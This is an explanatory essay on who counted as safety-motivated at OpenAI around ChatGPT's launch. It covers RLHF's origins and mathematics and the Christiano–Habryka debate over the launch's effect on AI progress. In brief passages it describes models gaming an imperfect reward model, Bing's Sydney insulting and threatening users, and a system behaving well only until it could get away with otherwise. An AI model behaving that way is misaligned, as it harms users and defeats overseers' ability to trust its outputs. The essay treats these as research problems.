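# Safety-motivated staff and the launch of ChatGPT, and what public statements show about an organisation's commitment to alignment

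## OpenAI in 2022 and who counts as safety-motivated

The San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's president announced a million users within the first five days, according to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes. Some of the people who built ChatGPT, or who developed the way OpenAI trained it, had gone into the field because they worried about the harm AI could do. Whether they affected the launch is disputed, as is whether any effect was for the better. More broadly, outsiders mostly judge an AI company by what its leaders and staff say in public, and it is unclear how much such statements show about the company's willingness to give up speed or money for safety.

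Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when people cannot easily check its work. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, connected alignment with existential risk in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. He imagined a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and pursue goals that differ from what people want. He guessed that failure to align AI makes humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that the failure never happens.

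### The company and the road to ChatGPT

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it put a profit-making company underneath, because, as OpenAI (2019) explained, it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, which stood at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without a stake could vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, then, most of the people with the last word in 2022 had nothing to gain from selling a chatbot. (The arrangement has changed since. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives 28 October 2025 as the date on which the company announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation,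 alongside a nonprofit now named the OpenAI Foundation.)

The history of ChatGPT starts in May 2020 with GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word). Soon afterwards OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API that let other firms' software use such models. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, who had helped create GPT-3, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. They founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

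On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credited the techniques to the company's alignment research. OpenAI finished training a newer series of models, GPT-3.5, early that year. It made ChatGPT by further training a GPT-3.5 model for conversation, using nearly the same method as for InstructGPT. The company released ChatGPT free as a "research preview", its term for a public release to gather feedback on an unfinished system (OpenAI, 2022). The method and the underlying model therefore existed many months before the launch.

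### Thirty people or ten

In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy. The best figures for 2022 come from *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which Jacob Hilton, then an employee, posted on the forum LessWrong that August. He counted roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He also wrote that researchers made up around half of the organisation, which implies a total staff of about 290. That fits reasonably well with the figure of about 375 in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Tiny Army vs Meta-Google’s Dream Team*, published after ChatGPT's launch. By Hilton's count, about a fifth of researchers and about a tenth of all staff worked on alignment.

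These are an insider's round numbers, and no personnel list supports them. Still, Hilton reviewed the post in May 2024, more than a year after leaving the company, and said its factual points were true when he wrote them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the number at around 10, "maybe a bit less", in the comments under Hilton's post. He was counting full-time equivalents, so someone who spends half their time on safety counts as half a person. The difference in units probably explains some of the gap, but most of it comes from a disagreement over what to count.

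Hilton's count of 30 included the researchers behind InstructGPT and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions, as well as those working on summarising books and on models that criticise their own output. Habryka regarded most of this as capabilities research. He argued that InstructGPT mainly made the API more useful to customers and so earned OpenAI more money. WebGPT troubled him more, because he thought it would encourage others to train models by letting them act on the internet and rewarding the results. Christiano disagreed about WebGPT because he thought nearly all the direct risk from OpenAI's work came from training smarter models and putting them into public use. If Habryka is right, the number of people doing alignment research was well below 30.

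Hilton counted only research staff and left out the applied side of the company, which handled commercial work. When a reader asked whether the 30 included people who adjusted prompts to reduce bias in a product's output, he said it did not.

*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a 2026 item from the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a later and much broader count. It lists the groups that the witness, Zico Kolter, described, including teams for alignment, for guardrails and evaluations, for the written specification of how models should behave, and for investigations. The increase from 30 to 200 is partly due to OpenAI's enormous growth by then, but a good share of the 200 would have fallen outside Hilton's boundary in any year.

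Hilton is the better source on where people worked within OpenAI in 2022, because he worked there. Habryka was guessing from outside and admitted that he might be wrong. But Habryka objected mainly because he doubted that the projects made anyone safer, and counting the staff who worked on them can't settle that question.

### Four tests

People call an OpenAI employee "safety-motivated" on at least four different grounds, and they rarely say which one they have in mind.

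Membership of the alignment team is the easiest criterion to check, because author lists and job titles show who did alignment research. But people who care about safety often work on other teams, so a count by team misses them. Hilton wrote that the main alignment team at the end of 2020 had seven members, of whom four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none was at Anthropic. One commenter called this literally true but misleading. As that commenter understood it, many of the people who clashed with OpenAI's leadership over safety had worked in engineering and other roles, and Amodei himself had led much of the capabilities research.

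A second test is the motive a person states. Hilton's impression, which he said did not rest on survey data, was that a minority of employees would name existential risk as their top reason for joining, with a larger share among people in safety roles. The weakness of this test is that people tell flattering or partial stories about themselves and each other. Accounts of Amodei's exit, for example, emphasise different reasons. In 2020 OpenAI described the new venture as probably focusing less on products and more on research. Business Today (2026) quotes Amodei as saying there was no point arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". An article in the Greek newspaper To Vima accepts that the founders had concerns about safety and adds old quarrels over power and credit. All of these accounts can be true together, so a stated motive is weak evidence.

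John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a stricter test in the discussion under Hilton's post. He asked whether the people on a project had actually considered if it would lower the chance of extinction, and whether they would have stopped if the answer had been no. Hilton's account of why he worked on WebGPT did not satisfy him, but Christiano's recollection did. Christiano wrote that members of the WebGPT team had wondered early on whether the project carried serious risks, and that he had told them the case for worry was weak. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments for worry had been more convincing. Wentworth accepted that this refuted him and corrected his comment. Wentworth's test is better than asking people what they care about, though here it still relied on the memory of one well-placed colleague.

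What people do later, especially at some personal sacrifice, can also be evidence of their motives. Fortune (2024) reported that, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's count, roughly half of some 30 people working on the safety of AGI had left by August 2024. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.) Kokotajlo suspected that those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building, but he could not speak for all of them. People also resign over pay or a bad manager, and some stay because they think they can achieve more from inside. Hilton noted that some employees came to care about existential risk only after they joined, so a resignation in 2024 is weak evidence of what someone wanted in 2022.

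The last test is which harm a person has in mind. At the launch, OpenAI warned of false answers, biased behaviour and compliance with harmful instructions. These are everyday harms, and a person can work on them without being concerned about extinction. Hilton's impression was that far more employees would have named reducing risk of some kind, or another of the company's founding principles, than existential risk. Most of the workforce may therefore count as safety-motivated on a loose definition, but not on a strict one that requires concern about existential risk.

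An employee can count as safety-motivated under some tests and not others, as an invented example shows. Marta joins OpenAI in 2021 and tells her interviewers that she fears AI could cause human extinction. The company assigns her to applied work, where she builds a filter that stops the chatbot from producing slurs. In 2024, when several of her friends resign over safety, she stays and accepts a promotion to work on the next model.

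| Test | Does Marta count as safety-motivated? |
|---|---|
| Team | No: she does no alignment research, and Hilton's 30 would leave her out |
| Stated motive | Yes |
| Later conduct | Doubtful: she may have stayed for the promotion, or because she thought the next model needed her |
| Kind of harm | Existential risk in what she fears, everyday harm in what she works on |

People can count Marta among the "safety people" or leave her out, depending on whether they want to credit that group with the launch, without saying anything false. Using two labels avoids most of this confusion. Alignment-focused staff are people whose job or team is alignment research, whatever their motives. Safety-motivated staff can have any job, but their statements or conduct suggest that reducing serious harm from AI is a main reason they do it. Judging by what she says, Marta is safety-motivated, but she is not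 alignment-focused.

### Taking part, making a difference, and in which direction

Even with clear labels, people can confuse what someone wants with what their work brings about. Neel Nanda, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Habryka had done this. Nanda said one can argue that InstructGPT mostly advanced capabilities, or that it was a poor choice of project for anyone worried about extinction, without claiming that its researchers meant to advance capabilities. Habryka granted that reasoning about other people's motives was "iffy", but defended doing it on the grounds that what OpenAI's staff would one day do with very powerful AI depended on those motives.

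In the case of ChatGPT, this confusion mixes up three questions: whether safety-motivated people took part in the launch, whether their involvement changed anything, and whether that change made the launch more or less careful.

Taking part is the easiest to establish, because OpenAI published a long list of contributors under its announcement and some of them came from alignment research. It is also weak evidence of influence, because a person could be listed without having changed anything.

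Showing that a person or group changed something requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. The difference is their counterfactual influence, which nobody can observe directly. In the argument over WebGPT, for example, a commenter found that Facebook's AI laboratory had published work on language models with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT came out. If so, the field was already heading that way, and the WebGPT team's influence on it, good or bad, was smaller than either its admirers or its critics assumed. Staff can also object to decisions without changing them. Christiano recalled that plenty of safety-focused staff had pushed back against decisions that sped up AI development, and he still concluded that OpenAI had sped it up. Those staff certainly took part in the arguments, but it is much harder to say how many decisions they changed.

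The direction of influence is even harder to judge, because one piece of work can make a launch both more and less careful. OpenAI credited training with human feedback for "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". Habryka thought the main purpose of the same training in InstructGPT was to make the product more useful. Both descriptions can be true, and a company can more comfortably release a chatbot to the public if it gives fewer offensive answers. Whether this counts as care depends on whether care means fewer bad answers at launch, more testing beforehand, a later or narrower release, or less pressure on rival companies to hurry.

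Marta's filter illustrates the whole difficulty. She plainly took part in the launch, but she changed very little if a colleague would have built much the same filter in her place. If no one else would have, and OpenAI would have held ChatGPT back until it had one, then her work both made the chatbot less offensive and brought its release forward. Given her own fears about extinction, the earlier release could well matter more than the slurs.

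## The training method that came from alignment research

Alignment researchers had their most traceable effect on ChatGPT through its training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate higher. They began developing it years before OpenAI had a chatbot to release. Few people dispute that history, but in early 2023 Christiano and Habryka argued at length over how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and whether other people would have used it anyway.

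### From backflips to GPT-3

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This suits video games, which already have a score, but it is hard to write a good formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues learned the score from people instead. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and its predictions replaced the formula. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

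Three of the six authors, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and the other three, including Jan Leike, worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The six gave a safety reason for the work: a system trained on a badly written formula may satisfy it without doing what its designers wanted. They did not claim to have invented learning from comparisons, and other researchers had published the same basic approach in 2012 for much simpler tasks. The advance in 2017 was to make it work with modern neural networks while asking people about less than 1% of what the program did.

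Christiano has since explained why he took this up. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model towards actions that people judge to be good. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. The more elaborate methods he had in mind as remedies all needed models to learn from expensive human judgments, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. He worked on RLHF to show that this kind of learning was practical, so that people would start on the harder problems. He first considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

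Work on language models came next, and progress was slower than Christiano had hoped. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who introduced the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype with an older kind of language model, but the results were too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and was more certain that language was the right area to work on. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. He then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team's 2020 paper on summarising text advanced the method enough that Christiano thought it was ready for use in products. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe ended up leading. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Leike, by then at OpenAI, took over the alignment team.

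Lowe and Leike led the project that produced InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the project as a joint effort of the alignment team. According to OpenAI, it was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. So alignment researchers began this line of work for reasons of long-term safety, and people from the same group brought it to paying customers.

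### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and has no particular tendency to do what the user asks. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports an example from Leike. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random webpage could. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

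OpenAI changed the model's behaviour in three steps, beginning with written demonstrations. It hired about 40 contractors, screened for their ability to spot harmful content. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and others they had written themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a process called supervised fine-tuning.

In the second step, the contractors (usually called labellers) saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

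loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward model gives the simple Moon answer 1.5 and the relativity answer 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the simple answer 73% of the time. If the labeller prefers the simple answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the two rewards apart. If the labeller prefers the relativity answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the rewards towards each other nearly three times as hard. The predicted preference would be 88% with a gap of 2 and 50% with no gap. Adding ten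 to every reward would change nothing, because the prediction depends only on the difference between rewards.

It makes sense that the reward model gives probabilities, because the labellers often disagreed. Any two of them chose the same answer about 73% of the time. For labellers whose choices were not in its training data, the model predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time, almost as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

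In the third step, the model that had learned from the demonstrations wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts. No person rated these. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Each answer's score had a deduction:

score = r(answer) − β × log( probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model )

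The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The number β sets how much is deducted from the score for a given move. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has made the simple Moon answer 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction is 0.1 times the logarithm of 20. That logarithm is about 3, so the deduction is about 0.3 and the score falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

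The deduction is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained to maximise its score without limit will produce bad answers that score well. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, training to the optimum makes the higher-scoring one e^(1/β) times as likely as the other. That is 2.7 times when β is 1 and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1. With a small β, the reward model's scores almost completely determine which answers are likely, even where those scores are mistaken. ChatGPT's long-windedness is a mild example of such a mistake. OpenAI attributed it to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

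### What the feedback did for InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples in its prompt, labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

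Those results compare InstructGPT with a model that had no training on instructions. The argument about ChatGPT depends more on what reinforcement learning added to the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time over those of a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations. That is a large improvement, and about what a reward gap of 1 would predict. But the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT's training also used all those rankings. Some of the difference might have disappeared if OpenAI had spent the money for the rankings on more demonstrations.

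Both kinds of training together used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI made a more modest claim on its website, that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. On that description, the method's value depends on what the underlying model can already do, and so on the people who build that model.

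The results on harm were mixed. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when a user asked for toxic text it produced much more than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but labellers also liked its answers least. During training OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, and InstructGPT mostly followed instructions even when they could lead to harm.

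Habryka's view that InstructGPT mainly made the product more useful therefore has considerable support. But the researchers saw usefulness as part of the safety case. They worried that companies would be unlikely to adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning any loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as intended. To lower it, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in during the third step. A method that customers will pay for is a success if the aim is for every AI company to use alignment methods, but its commercial appeal is a reason not to have built it if the main aim is to slow AI companies down.

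### What OpenAI changed for ChatGPT

OpenAI made slight changes to the method for ChatGPT, nearly all of them in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. It also took messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It repeated the process several times.

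InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. In OpenAI's launch example, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, and InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. OpenAI also tried to train ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, which Ouyang and colleagues had left for later work. This mattered more than the first change for a launch to the general public, because a company that sells to developers can vet each application before it goes live.

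### The method or the chat window

When Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, he wrote that it was not very important commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. This baffled Habryka, because ChatGPT had just become a sensation and he saw RLHF as "approximately the only difference" between it and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and that some people had justified working on it by denying this. He thought earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said outrageous things, and that RLHF gave companies fine control over what chatbots said.

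Christiano listed other differences. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary people, whereas its earlier models were for developers to build on. It was also free and easy for anyone to try. The underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and most people didn't know how good even GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT showed them several years' progress at once. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had simply trained the model to imitate good dialogues.

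Habryka's claim can't be right as he put it. GPT-3.5 was a stronger model than GPT-3, and AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had trained the series on a blend of text and code. One commenter thought ChatGPT's main advance was keeping track of longer conversations, and another cited an experiment suggesting that it could take in about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. Neither saw a connection with RLHF. This evidence doesn't settle whether ChatGPT would have done nearly as well without RLHF.

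Two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, offer the closest thing to a test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF.

For most of 2022, hardly anyone outside the company understood this. OpenAI described RLHF when it announced InstructGPT in January, and mentioned only in a footnote that the models on the API came from a "similar but slightly different" method. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus admitted spending months telling dozens of people about odd behaviour in 002 "due to RLHF", without anyone correcting the mistake. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a forum post from 2025, accuses the company of misleading readers for ten months. A reply disputes that OpenAI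 lied but grants that the company did little to clear the matter up.

The episode weakens Habryka's case in one respect. If language models needed RLHF to succeed commercially, it is odd that OpenAI, which had a working version, sold its main customers a model trained without it for ten months. Supervised training was probably good enough for developers because they could write careful prompts and filter the output, which members of the public do not do.

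Scale, a company that supplies human-labelled data, compared 003 with 002 soon after 003 came out. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested both models on labelling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, 003 scored more than 30% higher than 002, about matching 002's score with examples. 003 was also far better at writing rhyming poems, and its explanations beat 002's about three times out of four. It also wrote more, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for 002.

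So the older model could do the task, but needed a user who knew how to ask. That fits OpenAI's account of unlocking abilities, and suggests that RLHF was more useful for a public chatbot than for a developer's tool. Scale had an interest in the result, since it had provided OpenAI with the human feedback, but it published the test that 003 lost. A larger problem is that the two models may have differed in more than the training method. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available, which could have improved between one model and the next. The top-rated answers in 002's training came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have had RLHF. If so, 002 had already gained some of the benefits of RLHF by imitating them.

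It is also unclear how well 003 represents ChatGPT. AIwire wrote that the chatbot was based on 003, but OpenAI's announcement named only the GPT-3.5 series, and a user who inspected the chatbot's web traffic found a model labelled "text-davinci-002-render". VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that OpenAI had announced 003 on the Monday of the week ChatGPT launched. Few people could have got used to 003 by then, so many of those who were amazed by ChatGPT were comparing it with 002 or had no earlier model to compare it with.

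Christiano thought head-to-head comparisons of 002 and 003 showed a real but modest effect. Given the 73% from the InstructGPT paper and Scale's results without examples, "modest" seems slightly too low, at least for users who just type a question. But he was probably right that a supervised ChatGPT would have impressed people. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a course on these methods that draws on research from 2025, calls supervised training on instructions extremely powerful and says countless specialised models have succeeded with nothing else. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* says a model gets its knowledge and fluency from the first stage of training, and its habit of answering questions from supervised training. These are a teacher's judgments, not measurements. OpenAI kept the supervised step when it updated GPT-4o, a later model behind ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed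 with sycophancy*, quotes the company's explanation that the process began with supervised training on ideal responses.

### Sydney

A commenter in the 2023 discussion suggested that RLHF might help mainly by preventing terrible answers, and much less by improving good ones. A company deciding whether to launch would care a lot about terrible answers. Average scores on restaurant reviews can't measure how well RLHF prevents them, because the damage comes from rare failures, often ones that users are trying to provoke.

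In February 2023 Habryka thought he had an example in the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney was the product of the next best method, and no company could sell it. People had been trying to make ChatGPT misbehave for months, with much milder results. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

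The example is weaker than it looks. Gwern was guessing about the training, and even if the guess was correct, Microsoft may simply have done the supervised training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, though both had been trained without RLHF. Habryka called poor data a plausible explanation, but doubted it and offered to bet. Sydney also searched the web, so users could steer what it said by planting pages for it to find. They could not do this with ChatGPT at launch.

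Sydney had a strong language model and a chat window and was still an embarrassment, which counts against the idea that these two things fully explain ChatGPT's success. But Christiano's alternative to RLHF was supervised training on good dialogues, and Sydney is poor evidence about what that would have achieved if done carefully. In the only direct comparison in the InstructGPT paper, the supervised model was the least toxic, which favours supervised training. OpenAI had not yet trained those models to refuse anything, so the result doesn't settle whether supervised training would have been enough for ChatGPT.

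### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was sure somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually. He said his group had worked on it before it mattered commercially, when others had little reason to. If nobody had developed it, he thought, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without prompting from alignment researchers, though Habryka disagreed with him about Schulman.

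Habryka wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. He would change his mind if a team elsewhere with no ties to Christiano's circle had built one.

DeepMind is a partial counterexample. In 2022 it published Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with human preferences and reinforcement learning. But Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work on RLHF, had moved to DeepMind and co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow also involved someone from the same small group of people. The earlier research that Ouyang and colleagues cite is better evidence for Christiano's view. By 2019 several academic groups had used human feedback as a reward in dialogue,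 translation and other areas. Other teams had also trained language models to follow instructions by supervised learning on academic datasets. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to OpenAI's versions of two of those models, FLAN and T0, nearly four times out of five.

The idea of RLHF was already in circulation, but nobody outside the circle of alignment researchers had invested in the hard part, which was making it work on a very large model with dozens of paid labellers. Alignment researchers probably brought RLHF forward, perhaps by a year or more, though that figure is a guess. The industry would probably have reached it without them, especially once chatbots began to make money. ChatGPT itself might hardly have been delayed without RLHF, if OpenAI had been willing to launch it with supervised training alone.

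One critic responded to the point about replacement by arguing that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous technology. Christiano answered that doing something earlier or differently does make a difference, and that in most of science this is the main difference anyone makes. He was right about that, but as with WebGPT, if others would have done the work anyway, that reduces its benefits as well as its harms. Habryka complained that some people claimed the benefits of their RLHF work by saying it might well not happen without them, but then called its commercial effects inevitable.

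Christiano had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But he underestimated how large models would have to be for those techniques to start giving interesting results by a factor of about 100, so most of the follow-up work had to wait. He found this the most convincing argument that the early start had achieved little, because researchers could have waited for RLHF to arrive and spent the time on something else.

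### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano first called this unreasonable. He argued that so many other things had affected investment, including GPT-3, better chips and Google's own decisions, that giving each as much credit would add up to far more than the total invested.

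Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of that variation came from products succeeding or failing. Products would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. This didn't seem excessive to him for what he considered by far the biggest AI product in years. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

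Much of the disagreement about money was a misunderstanding, because Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of investment. An extra $10 billion is only 2% to 5% of $200 billion to $500 billion, and he said he could probably accept that. They still disagreed about how much sooner the launch would bring AGI.

| Premise | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| What drew people to ChatGPT | Mostly the chat format, free access and unnoticed progress in the underlying models | RLHF accounts for at least half |
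| How long the public would otherwise have underrated language models | Until the release of GPT-4 at the latest, probably | A single launch can change the course of events |
| How much the extra money speeds up AGI | About as much as other AI investment | 3 to 5 times as much, because more of it goes straight into AGI research |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of the launch | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

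The third row accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. Christiano estimated that a lasting rise of 2% to 5% in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Multiplying that by Habryka's 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Habryka got the rest from a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. Behind this is a more general difference that Christiano described. He tends to explain events by underlying trends, while Habryka tends to see them as contingent. Someone who thinks the public was bound to discover language models within months will think any one launch made little difference, whoever built it.

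All of these figures are guesses, and both men said so about at least some of their own. They also estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT, which is larger than the effect of RLHF alone. On Habryka's numbers, RLHF accounts for at least half of the 8 to 16 weeks, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, before allowing for the chance that someone else would have developed it. Christiano's estimate was much lower. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and on training early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. That is very little time compared with his forecasts for transformative AI, which the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gave in October 2023 as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

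They also disagreed about whether speeding up AI in this way was bad. Christiano thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more sudden. He preferred a gradual rise in spending, and he expected most useful safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous and showed the problems in a form people could study. Habryka worried less about the weeks lost than about which companies had joined the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the companies already in the lead, and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation, because they could afford it more easily than smaller rivals.

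Christiano conceded to his critics that there was a serious argument that safety-motivated people had done harm at OpenAI by deciding to help train large language models at all. He thought this argument had little to do with RLHF.

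## Who worked on ChatGPT and what is known of their motives

Whether that argument applies to ChatGPT depends partly on who built it and what they were trying to do. The main source on who built it is the list of acknowledgements under OpenAI's launch post, which has 87 names and no job titles. The author lists of earlier papers show what some of these people had worked on before.

### Eighty-seven names

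The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, nine of whom are among the 87. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), on a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, has 18 authors, and nine of them are also among the 87. Three people (Long Ouyang, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman) worked on both papers, so the two papers account for 15 of the 87. Stephanie Lin brings the total to 16. She wrote TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, with Hilton and Owain Evans, according to the reference list of *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023).

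Not all of these people were alignment staff. Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT a joint project of the alignment team but marked only nine of its 20 authors as primary. Five of those nine are on the ChatGPT list. A sixth person on the list, Hilton, led WebGPT and counted it as alignment research.

| People on the ChatGPT list | What the documents show | Alignment-focused in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
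| Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe | Led the InstructGPT project; Leike headed the alignment team | Yes |
| Long Ouyang, Carroll Wainwright, Diogo Almeida | Primary authors of InstructGPT | Yes |
| Jacob Hilton | Led WebGPT | Yes, if WebGPT was alignment research |
| Katarina Slama | Author of InstructGPT | Probably |
| Stephanie Lin | First author of TruthfulQA | Probably |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Author of InstructGPT; worked on policy | Policy rather than alignment |
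| John Schulman | Author of both papers; led the reinforcement learning team | Disputed |
| Six other authors of WebGPT | Nothing beyond that paper | Unclear |
| Steven Bills, Lilian Weng | Authors of neither paper | Unclear |

Agarwal's policy role comes from Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an article for MIT Technology Review.

The strict count is therefore 6 of 87, or 7%, and the loose one is 16, or 18%. By Hilton's figures, alignment researchers made up about a tenth of OpenAI's staff, so their share of the credits roughly matched their share of the staff. Both counts could be too low, because Bills, Weng or others may have done safety work that led to neither paper. The loose count could also be too high, since an engineer might have built WebGPT's browser without caring about alignment. Neither count measures how many of the 87 were safety-motivated, and most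 of them have not said publicly why they did the work.

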